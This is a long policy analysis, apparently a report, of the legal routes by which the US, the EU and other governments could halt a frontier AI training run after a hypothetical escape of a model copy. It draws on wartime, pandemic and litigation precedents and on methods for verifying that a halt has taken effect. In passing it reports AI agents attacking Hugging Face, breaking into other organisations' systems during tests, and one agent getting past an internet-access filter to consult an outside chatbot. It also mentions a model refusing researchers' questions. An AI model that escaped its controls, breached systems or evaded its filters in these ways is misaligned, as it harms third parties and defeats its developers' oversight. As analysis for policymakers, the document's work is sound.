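The US government ended civilian car production in 1942 even though carmakers had no licences it could suspend. It used the wartime allocation power that preceded section 101 of the DPA. In a case about a different production order, District Judge Bard traced the War Production Board's authority to an Act of June 1940 and an executive order that President Roosevelt signed on 16 January 1942. The government sought an injunction in that case against someone who was violating the order, so even in wartime it sometimes needed a court to enforce its orders.

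US officials froze car sales on 1 January 1942 and announced that production would end. They first chose 15 January, but moved the date to 2 February after more than 400 dealers met a House committee, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942). Production had ended completely by 22 February, according to Automotive History's *January 1, 1942*, leaving 520,000 cars for drivers the government considered essential. The factories made no more civilian cars until October 1945 (*The Auto Industry Goes to War*).

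The car industry shutdown is the nearest legal precedent for a halt order under the DPA, and it took a month or more. Some of that delay was a political choice, since later that year the same Board told gold mines to begin closing immediately. Car factories also had to use up parts and convert machinery, delays that an AI developer would not face.

The carmakers had little reason to sue, because the government wanted their factories to make tanks, trucks and aircraft and paid for the work. An AI developer might be as cooperative if officials rented its chips at a good price, but not if they left the chips idle.

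### Shops and restaurants in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American governors closed more businesses than regulators could have inspected. On 19 March 2020, Governor Tom Wolf of Pennsylvania used the state's emergency management law to order every business that was not "life-sustaining" to close its premises by 8 p.m. the same day. More than 40,000 businesses asked for exemptions, and officials took about two weeks to process them.

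Some of the closed businesses petitioned the Pennsylvania Supreme Court directly, and it upheld Wolf's order on 13 April. The court held that a temporary closure to protect public health was not a taking, and that the chance to request an exemption was a sufficient hearing in an emergency. Wolf began easing the restrictions county by county in May. Courts generally held that governments did not owe closed businesses compensation, but Congress provided about $800 billion in mostly forgivable loans to small businesses.

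Courts in some other states ruled against such orders. On 13 May 2020 the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down a stay-at-home order by four votes to three, and some bars opened that night. The majority said that the order, signed by the state's top health official, was a rule because it bound everyone in Wisconsin, and that she could issue a rule only by following the state's rulemaking procedure. In October the Michigan Supreme Court held that a 1945 emergency law had unconstitutionally given the governor the legislature's power.

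The Wisconsin decision is another reason to address a halt order to a named developer. An order to stop every training run above a certain size looks much more like a rule, and federal agencies have their own procedures for making rules. Agencies can skip some of those steps in an emergency, but a developer could then challenge the decision to skip them as well.

### China's tutoring companies

China banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021, though there was no sudden emergency. On 24 July, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, published a joint policy on reducing schoolchildren's workload. It required companies that taught school subjects to children up to about 15 to become non-profits by the end of the year, and barred them from raising money on the stock market or teaching these subjects at weekends. Shares in TAL Education and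 New Oriental, two of the largest companies, had already fallen by more than half on 23 July as news of the policy spread.

China's 2021 policy on private tutoring barred local governments from approving new tutoring centres, which already needed licences. Many online tutors had only needed to file their details with the authorities, but the policy required them to apply for approval. Beijing therefore created the power to refuse them in the same document that restricted the industry. The Education Ministry said in February 2022 that the number of tutoring centres had fallen from about 124,000 to under 10,000.

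The companies had no realistic way to challenge the policy, because Chinese courts do not hear direct suits against national policy documents. The government announced no compensation for the companies. American officials probably could not license AI training this way without Congress.

Enforcement was weaker where officials could not see the teaching. Some tutors began working in private homes, and within weeks the ministry warned about tutors who posed as domestic staff.

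### The orders compared

The table lists the cases from the fastest to the slowest.

| Case | Legal basis | From decision to effect | Duration | Court challenge | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | FAA's control of air traffic | Under five hours | Two days for most flights | None that affected the closure | $5 billion in grants from Congress |
| Pennsylvania businesses, 2020 | Governor's emergency powers | Hours | About two months or more | State's top court upheld the order in under a month | None owed; federal loans, mostly forgivable |
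| German reactors, 2011 | Atomic Energy Act, section 19(3) | One to three days | Three months, then permanent under a new law | Courts ruled Hesse's orders unlawful in 2013 | EnBW's claim failed; about €2.4 billion for the later phase-out |
| US deepwater drilling, 2010 | Suspension power over offshore leases | Two days | Four and a half months, with a 20-day gap | Judge blocked the first order after 25 days | None from the government |
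| US civilian cars, 1942 | Wartime allocation power | A month or more | Until October 1945 | No major challenge | None for lost sales; war contracts |
| Chinese tutoring, 2021 | Party and government policy, enforced through licences | About five months | No end date | No realistic route | None announced |

### What AI training shares with the fast cases

The FAA, the Interior Department and the German states could act quickly because they knew which companies to contact and had legal authority over them before the crisis began. Pennsylvania had no list of businesses to contact, but anyone walking past could see whether a shop was open.

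AI training is well suited to a fast order because it has few operators. Officials could stop the hypothetical run by reaching at most three companies, which is far easier than handling 40,000 requests for exemptions. The developer could also comply faster than an oil company, which has to make a well safe before leaving it.

Large clusters are easy to find, but it is harder to check what they are doing. Officials can see that a plane is grounded or that a reactor has stopped supplying the grid, but a data centre can use a lot of power without training anything. If the order let the developer run its released models on the same chips, electricity use would not show whether training had stopped. Officials could require the company to switch the chips off, but this would strengthen its claim for compensation.

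AI training also lacks a regulator whose inspectors already know the sites. Interior Department inspectors had checked most of the 33 rigs in the weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and German states had supervised their reactors for decades. Officials using the Defense Production Act's inspection power would need people who could read a cluster's records and recognise a training run labelled as something else. Until they had such people, the government would have to rely on what the cloud provider told it.

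The lack of a licence requirement for AI training would matter most when a halt ended. A company that needs a permit has to wait for the regulator to act. After Salazar lifted the drilling moratorium in October 2010, his department did not approve the first permit for the kind of deepwater well it had stopped until 28 February 2011, so the wait was about as long as the moratorium. An AI developer could restart training from its last checkpoint the day a halt order expired or a judge blocked it.

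## How fast would an order take effect, and how long would it survive in court?

Officials could probably stop the hypothetical training run within a day of deciding to, because only three companies need to receive the order and none has much reason to defy it. The developer could be before a judge by the following afternoon. Even if the order was unlawful, a ruling that let training resume would probably take from about a week to several months.

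### The first night

Officials would need more time to establish the facts than to write the order. They would have to find out which cluster was running the job, who owned it and who held the lease, and they would need a short written account of what the escaped copy had done. A judge would read that account within days, and the government could lose the case over a mistake in it. For an order under the DPA, the Commerce Department would also have to write the plan that its rules require. If the President signed the order himself, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would normally check it first.

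Commerce could email the order to the three companies' lawyers and phone them to confirm it had arrived. The time of arrival matters because a company cannot wilfully disobey an order it has not seen.

The developer could end the run in minutes, but lawyers would need longer to work out what the order covered, such as whether small experiments could continue. Complying would cost the developer $4.8 million a day at the price assumed earlier, but its executives would risk prison if they refused, so most lawyers would advise them to stop the run immediately and sue the next day.

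### From complaint to the Supreme Court

The developer would sue the Commerce Secretary and his department, because courts very rarely issue injunctions against a president personally. It could usually file in federal court either in Washington, D.C., or where it has its headquarters. It would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant after reading a few sworn statements and hearing the lawyers by video. Two to four weeks later, the judge would hold a fuller hearing on a preliminary injunction.

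Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent guide to the timetable. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* records that Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the designation on 27 February 2026 and that Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin scheduled a video conference for the next day and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which she delayed for a week so that the government could appeal. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the injunction took effect on 2 April, 34 days after Hegseth's order. Anthropic took ten of those days to sue, and a developer with 100,000 idle chips would sue sooner.

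The losing side could appeal at once and ask the appeals court to suspend the ruling. The next step is an emergency application to the Supreme Court, which has no fixed timetable. In April 2025 the justices issued an order at about 1 a.m. that stopped the government from deporting a group of Venezuelan detainees, only hours after the detainees' lawyers had asked. They took 106 days that year to decide the government's application in a birthright citizenship case, according to the dates in SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc*. The detainees might never have been able to return, whereas a developer can restart a halted run, so the justices would have less reason to hurry unless officials had also ordered the developer to delete the weights.

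### The four-factor test

To get a preliminary injunction, the developer must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm before the case ends, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. When the defendant is the government, judges treat the last two as one question. Federal courts in California apply a softer test, in which serious doubts about an order's legality can be enough if the hardship falls mostly on the developer.

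Irreparable harm usually means harm that money cannot repair. A company's lost revenue can still qualify when a federal order causes it, because companies generally cannot recover damages from the federal government for an unlawful order. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's financial losses were irreparable for this reason in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the company's parallel case in Washington. Government lawyers could reply that a halted developer can claim compensation for a taking, but they would then be arguing that the Treasury might owe the developer money, which they would deny if the developer sued for compensation.

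The same ruling weakened the argument that any restriction on speech is irreparable harm. Anthropic had claimed that the Pentagon was punishing it for its opinions, but the judges answered that it had not shown it was speaking any less during the lawsuit. They also used statements by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, against it. He had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told staff that the public saw them as heroes. A developer ordered to halt training would want to reassure its investors in much the same way, and the government would use those statements against it in court.

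### Security claims and secret evidence

Judges can refuse an injunction without deciding whether the government broke the law. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups trying to protect whales had won limits on the Navy's sonar training off California. The Supreme Court lifted the limits because senior officers had sworn that realistic training was vital, without deciding whether the Navy had violated environmental law.

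The D.C. Circuit took the same approach with Anthropic, calling the legal questions "novel and difficult" without answering them. It refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. A halt order would also harm a single company financially. But the Pentagon was choosing its own supplier, whereas a halt order would stop a company's private work. The government would therefore have to prove that the danger to the public was real.

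The strength of the government's evidence could decide the case. In August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of that evidence, "The record is slim." In September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon and found "ample support" for its decision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two courts applied different statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the D.C. case covers manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive. Anthropic has since asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit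 Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Officials might say that their best evidence is secret. IEEPA expressly lets the government show classified material to the judge without showing it to the other side, and judges sometimes allow this under other laws too. But judges may distrust a secret claim about a model because they cannot ask the developer's engineers whether it is correct. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court relied only on the public evidence, although the government had also filed classified evidence.

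After an accident like the hypothetical one, the government would have little need for secret evidence, because the damaged companies could describe what had happened to them and the developer would have the logs from the test. The government would struggle more with expertise, since the developer would know far more about the model than any official who testified.

### Limits on what a court can review

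The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets judges set aside a decision that an agency has not properly explained, which is how the drilling companies beat Interior Secretary Salazar's moratorium. Federal law exempts most export decisions from judicial review under the APA, so a judge could not strike down an export letter simply because it gave no reasons. But a company that disobeyed the letter would be entitled to a formal hearing before Commerce could fine it.

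The DPA has no such exemption, so an order from Commerce would be open to the same kind of challenge as Salazar's. The President might avoid this by signing the order himself, since the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the APA does not apply to presidents. The developer would then try to sue the officials who carried out the order.

In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which block a government order or policy for everyone it affects and not just the people who sued. Judges can still give a plaintiff "complete relief", even if that also helps other people.

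The ruling changes little for an order to one developer. If that developer sued, complete relief would have to cover the order to its cloud provider too, because it couldn't resume training without the provider's chips. The ruling would matter much more for an industry-wide halt. If one developer won, it could resume training while its rivals stayed halted until they won their own cases. The Court pointed to class actions as the proper way to protect a large group, but a class must be so large that naming every member as a plaintiff would be impracticable. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a judge would probably tell them to sue in their own names.

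The Court left open whether the APA lets a judge vacate an agency's action, meaning cancel it for everyone. Judge Lin vacated the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in August. Because ECRA is exempt from that part of the APA, companies fighting an industry-wide export control probably could not ask a judge to vacate it either.

The government can also end a case by withdrawing the order, since courts decide only live disputes. Legion LegalTech's suit over the Fable-Mythos directive ended without a ruling after the government withdrew the directive. But there are exceptions. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because it had not shown that it would never put him back. Judges can also rule on a dispute that ends too quickly to reach judgment but is likely to recur, and this exception would probably cover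 a ten-day halt. Even so, a ruling that came months after the halt would help the developer only against future orders.

Congress can set different rules for a particular power, and a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act includes its own review procedure.

### How long past orders lasted

The table gives the dates for six orders, with the number of days since each order in brackets. Each row lists the lawsuit that led to the first ruling, if there was one. The tariff row starts with the April 2025 order on trade deficits.

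| Order | Issued | Lawsuit | First ruling against it | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 9 April (1) | 30 April (22) | 2 June 1952 (55) |
| Drilling moratorium | 28 May 2010 | 7 June (10) | 22 June (25) | 12 October 2010 (137), with a 20-day gap |
| WeChat order | 6 August 2020 | 21 August (15) | 19 September (44) | Never took effect; withdrawn 9 June 2021 (307) |
| Eviction order | 3 August 2021 | 4 August (1) | 26 August (23) | 26 August 2021 (23) |
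| IEEPA tariffs | 2 April 2025 | 14 April (12) | 28 May (56) | 20 February 2026 (324) |
| Fable-Mythos directive | 12 June 2026 | 23 June (11) | None | 30 June 2026 (18) |

Four of these orders took effect and later lost in court, and each lasted at least three weeks before the first ruling against it. Appeals courts suspended the steel ruling the same day and the tariff ruling the next day, so both orders stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided. Three weeks is nearly a quarter of a 90-day training run, so an order with a weak legal basis could do much of what officials wanted before a court stopped it.

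Judges have sometimes moved much faster. A judge in Seattle blocked Trump's birthright citizenship order three days after he signed it in January 2025. But that order was not due to affect anyone for 30 days, and the WeChat order allowed 45, so in both cases the judge could block the policy before it started. A halt order would have no such delay, so the chips would sit idle while the judge considered the case.

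The travel ban of January 2017 is a better counterexample, because it took effect at once. Trump signed it on a Friday, a judge in Brooklyn blocked part of it the next day, and a judge in Seattle blocked most of the rest the following Friday. An appeals court refused to revive it. The judges did not need expert evidence to see that officials were holding people with valid visas at airports. A judge might block a halt order almost as quickly if the order cited no statute. If the order cited the DPA and described an actual escape, the judge would probably want to hear from engineers on both sides first, and the order could last a month or more.

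### If the developer refuses

A developer prosecuted for ignoring the order could argue in its defence that the order was invalid. It would lose that defence if the government first obtained a court injunction. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King Jr., who had marched in defiance of an injunction instead of challenging it. The Court refused to consider whether the injunction was constitutional. If the developer refused to comply, government lawyers would therefore seek an injunction the same day and send the cloud provider a separate order without waiting for the judge's ruling.

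The developer is more likely to comply partially than to refuse openly. It might stop the main run but continue smaller ones under another name, or claim that its work on the last checkpoint was only testing.

### Checking that the run has stopped

Commerce could ask a named executive for a sworn statement listing every checkpoint and the time training stopped. Lying to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, so the executive would have a strong reason to be truthful. The cloud provider could check the statement against its own records of which jobs ran on which machines.

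Traffic between the chips can also help show whether they are training a model. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging results after every step, whereas chips that answer customers' questions mostly work in small groups. A provider can see the difference without reading the data. Traffic is less useful for detecting post-training, because some post-training methods have the model produce enormous numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, which looks much more like ordinary use.

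Officials could also record a digital fingerprint of the last checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If inspectors later found a newer version, they would know that training had continued. They would not find a copy the developer had hidden on another provider's machines.

### Restarting after an injunction

After a judge blocked the order, the developer could restart quickly only if it still had the chips. If the provider had rented them to someone else, or the government had assigned them to defence work, the developer might not get them back quickly through an injunction against Commerce.

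The government would immediately ask the judge to delay the injunction while it appealed. Judge Lin allowed a week in March but refused the same request when she gave her final judgment in August. In a week the developer could complete about 8 percent of a 90-day run, and an appeals court that later restored the halt could not easily undo that progress. A cautious judge could let training resume only if the developer kept the original checkpoint and worked without an internet connection. The appeals court could then send the developer back to that checkpoint, but officials would again have to trust the developer not to keep a copy of the newer weights.

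## Can a government get a pause without a legal order?

Officials would probably ask the developer to stop training before they ordered it to. A request needs no statutory authority, and if the developer agrees, no judge has to decide whether a power to "allocate" covers halting a training run. The developer would have reasons to agree, since it may sell to the government and would know that an order could follow.

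### Pressure without an order

Ten years after Truman lost the steel case, President Kennedy got steel companies to reverse a price increase without a legal order. On 10 April 1962 the chairman of U.S. Steel told him that the company was raising its prices by $6 a ton, and most of its big rivals soon followed. Kennedy had no power to set steel prices, but he attacked the companies at a press conference, the Defense Department began moving orders to steelmakers that had not raised prices, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation. FBI agents woke reporters at night to question them about an executive's remarks. U.S. Steel withdrew the increase on 13 April.

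Officials could use the same tools on an AI developer. They could also threaten to use the DPA or send an export letter, and the second threat is credible now that Commerce has sent one to Anthropic. But U.S. Steel gave in partly because a few competitors had held their prices and would have taken its customers. Competition would instead discourage an AI developer from pausing, because it would lose ground to every rival that kept training. It would therefore want to know whether officials were asking its rivals to stop too.

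### What officials asked of Anthropic in June

By the government's account, the Fable-Mythos directive followed a failed request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an unnamed official who told Axios that the administration "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models but was unsuccessful". The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

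Anthropic disputes this. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the company says it received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details, and that nobody genuinely asked it to cooperate. Both accounts could be partly true, since an official may consider a call with a 90-minute deadline a request. Neither side has published a written record that would settle what officials asked for, or whether they first asked before the launch on 9 June.

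CEPA also reports that OpenAI limited the release of its most advanced model, citing similar White House concerns about hacking. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company holding back a model because of the government's informal views. Anthropic's experience may have helped persuade OpenAI, although OpenAI may have had its own doubts about the model. A limited release is much easier to accept than a halt, because the company can keep training.

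### A voluntary review before release

Ten days before the directive, Trump signed an order meant to make government review of new models routine. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners with the government's help.

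Several developers had agreed in May to give the Commerce Department early access to their models, according to the accounting firm EY. Trump nearly issued the order that month but withdrew it over fears that it would slow the industry. Lawyers at the firm Cravath told Slaughter and May that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

Nobody can enforce the framework. Trump's order disclaims compulsory licensing, so a developer can ignore the framework. The order also creates no rights that a company could assert in court, so a developer that takes part could not rely on it to sue if officials kept its model for 60 days.

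Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order creates significant machinery for government oversight. This could help on the first night of a crisis. If the developer in the imaginary case had already asked for a review of its half-trained model, some officials would know what the model could do and which engineers to call. But the developer could keep training during the review.

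Taking part also offers a company little protection, since government testing before the launch did not save Fable 5 from the June directive.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

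They agreed that companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities during training as well as after release, and should keep the models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor would each check that the controls work, and an independent board committee would make sure the company fixes any problems. No published account includes a promise to stop training if a control fails.

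The accord adds no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also sets up no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. A company that broke its promises would face little more than a slow FTC deception case.

The accord would be more useful for deciding when to restart. Suppose the imaginary developer says it has fixed the fault. If it has signed the accord, officials could ask it to wait until its outside auditor confirms the fix, and it would find the request hard to refuse in public.

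### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 is the best recent test of threats against a developer willing to refuse. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to provide more, but officials seeking a pause could make the same kinds of threats.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in its August ruling. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

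On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. He said he might instead use the DPA to make the company provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth never used the DPA, but he then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

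The two threats contradicted each other, which later hurt the government in court. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that using the DPA would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. When she first blocked the measures in March, she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she made her injunction permanent, ruling that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the statute they relied on.

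In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The judges found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before acting, but called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. They also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public campaigning on AI safety, had prompted the designation.

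Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin had considered what was probably the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. The dissenting D.C. Circuit judge thought FASCSA, the 2018 law, required malicious intent.

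One designation is therefore blocked and the other remains in force. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit is still pending, and the government opposed it on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Congress may also act. A defence bill would stop officials from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a forum post about the July hearing.

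A $200 million contract would pay for the imaginary cluster for about six weeks at the price assumed earlier. Threatening to cancel such a contract might win a short pause, but probably not a long one. A ban on dealing with other contractors would hurt far more, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But Judge Lin held that Hegseth had no legal authority for that ban.

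Officials would face less legal risk if they put a pause clause in Pentagon contracts from the start. A developer that wanted Pentagon business would agree to stop a training run on request after a serious accident, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else if the developer refused. The clause would not bind a developer that didn't want the business.

### When a request becomes coercion

Officials are free to ask, argue and criticise, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce a private company into suppressing speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with a reminder that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban a book, but a distributor stopped selling the titles.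 The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers and banks in New York, urged them to reconsider their ties with gun groups. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered the insurance market Lloyd's leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if proven, would be unlawful coercion. Judges consider an official's words and tone, whether she has power over the company, whether the company saw a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. But in 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

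In both cases officials pressured a middleman. Similarly, in the imaginary case, officials could call the cloud provider and warn that it might lose federal contracts if it kept serving the developer.

The developer could use these cases only if a judge accepted that training is speech, or that officials were punishing the developer for its opinions. Otherwise, the law limits informal pressure much less. Officials may generally threaten to use a power they really have, and a judge usually can't review a phone call under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review only an agency's final actions.

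Customers would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court threw out the case 6–3, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused particular removals or would cause more. A customer who lost access after a developer quietly agreed to a government request would have the same difficulty.

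### The pauses that companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August 2026 without any public order. The pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and learns from its scores. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests.

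OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access on the 20th and consulted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference in which its most capable models used tools. A halt order that broad would be very hard to defend in court. OpenAI could pause within days because it knew which systems were at risk and needed nobody's permission.

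There is no public evidence that officials asked for any of these pauses. Each followed accidents at the company that paused, and Trump was arguing against a slowdown in September. Government pressure may still have played some part. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI companies, reportedly for weeks by then. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed US government websites, so the government had a complaint of its own. The accidents probably explain most of the companies' decisions, and fear of regulators probably gave them another reason to act quickly.

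### Making a pause last

A developer that agrees to a government request can stop training within minutes, and the two sides can change the terms the next day without any paperwork. The terms can let harmless work continue and cover activities that no statute mentions. But the developer can also change its mind. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards, which left the decision entirely to OpenAI.

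Outsiders also struggle to judge whether an informal request is justified. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the voluntary review framework, which officials had kept confidential. Developers may not know where the classified threshold lies, and the Cravath lawyers worry that a few officials make the decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly received Amazon's warning about Anthropic's model, although he does not oversee AI testing.

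This leaves room for favouritism. Amazon also competes with Anthropic, and the officials who acted on Amazon's warning might never phone a developer that had supported the President. A formal order can be just as unfair, but the developer can demand the government's reasons in court.

The imaginary developer would probably agree to stop for a day or two, because its executives would not want to have to explain a refusal if a second copy escaped. They would resist a pause of several weeks, especially if their rivals were still training, so officials would need to spend those first days preparing an order in case the developer changed its mind.

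If the developer accepted a longer pause, a consent decree could make it binding. The Justice Department would file a lawsuit and a settlement together, and once a judge approved the settlement, breaking it would be contempt of court. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that a consent decree can go further than anything the judge could have ordered after a trial, provided it stays within the general scope of the complaint and serves the purposes of the law behind it. The developer's consent could therefore make up for some of the weakness in the government's legal case. In return, the developer would probably want a fixed end date and a promise that Commerce would not send an export letter in the meantime.

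## What could governments outside the United States do?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a regulator with express powers over the most capable AI models. But those powers are aimed at models on the market, and the model in the imaginary case hasn't been put on the market. Britain and China have emergency laws broad enough to stop almost any activity, and in 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of decisions at a chipmaker. This section compares these powers by supposing that the same accident happened at a local developer in each place, on chips in a local data centre.

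### The European Commission's new powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and stricter duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes such a risk if training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting order. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. It has had its main enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

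The European Commission's AI Office usually starts by demanding information. If the answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The office can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the machines that host the model.

The Commission can then act under Article 93. The official text (European Commission, *Article 93*) says it "may request" a company to comply with some of its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must evaluate the model before asking for risk reduction, but Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal. The AI Office can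 also negotiate first and make the company's promises binding.

This could take months, so the European Commission gave itself a faster route. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The regulation sets no waiting period for these measures. A fine takes longer, because the company must have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

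Companies would probably challenge the faster route. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry group, argued while the rule was in draft that the Act allows interim measures against AI systems but not against the models inside them, and that the Commission cannot give itself a power the Act does not contain. It also complained that companies had no right to be heard first. The argument about powers is stronger, because the Commission based the rule on two clauses about how it conducts evaluations and imposes fines. On hearings, the Act's preamble, reprinted by Springlex (2024), gives companies the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law, but that law lets officials act first in urgent cases and hear the company afterwards.

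A company could challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, but suing does not suspend the decision. The court's president can suspend it, though rarely does so for a purely financial loss unless the loss threatens the company's survival. American judges are more willing to treat financial losses as irreparable harm.

The Commission has shown that it wants companies to take these powers seriously. When a journalist asked its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, he answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the AI Office is small, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

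The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. One set of requests asked about safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

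### Does the AI Act cover a model in training?

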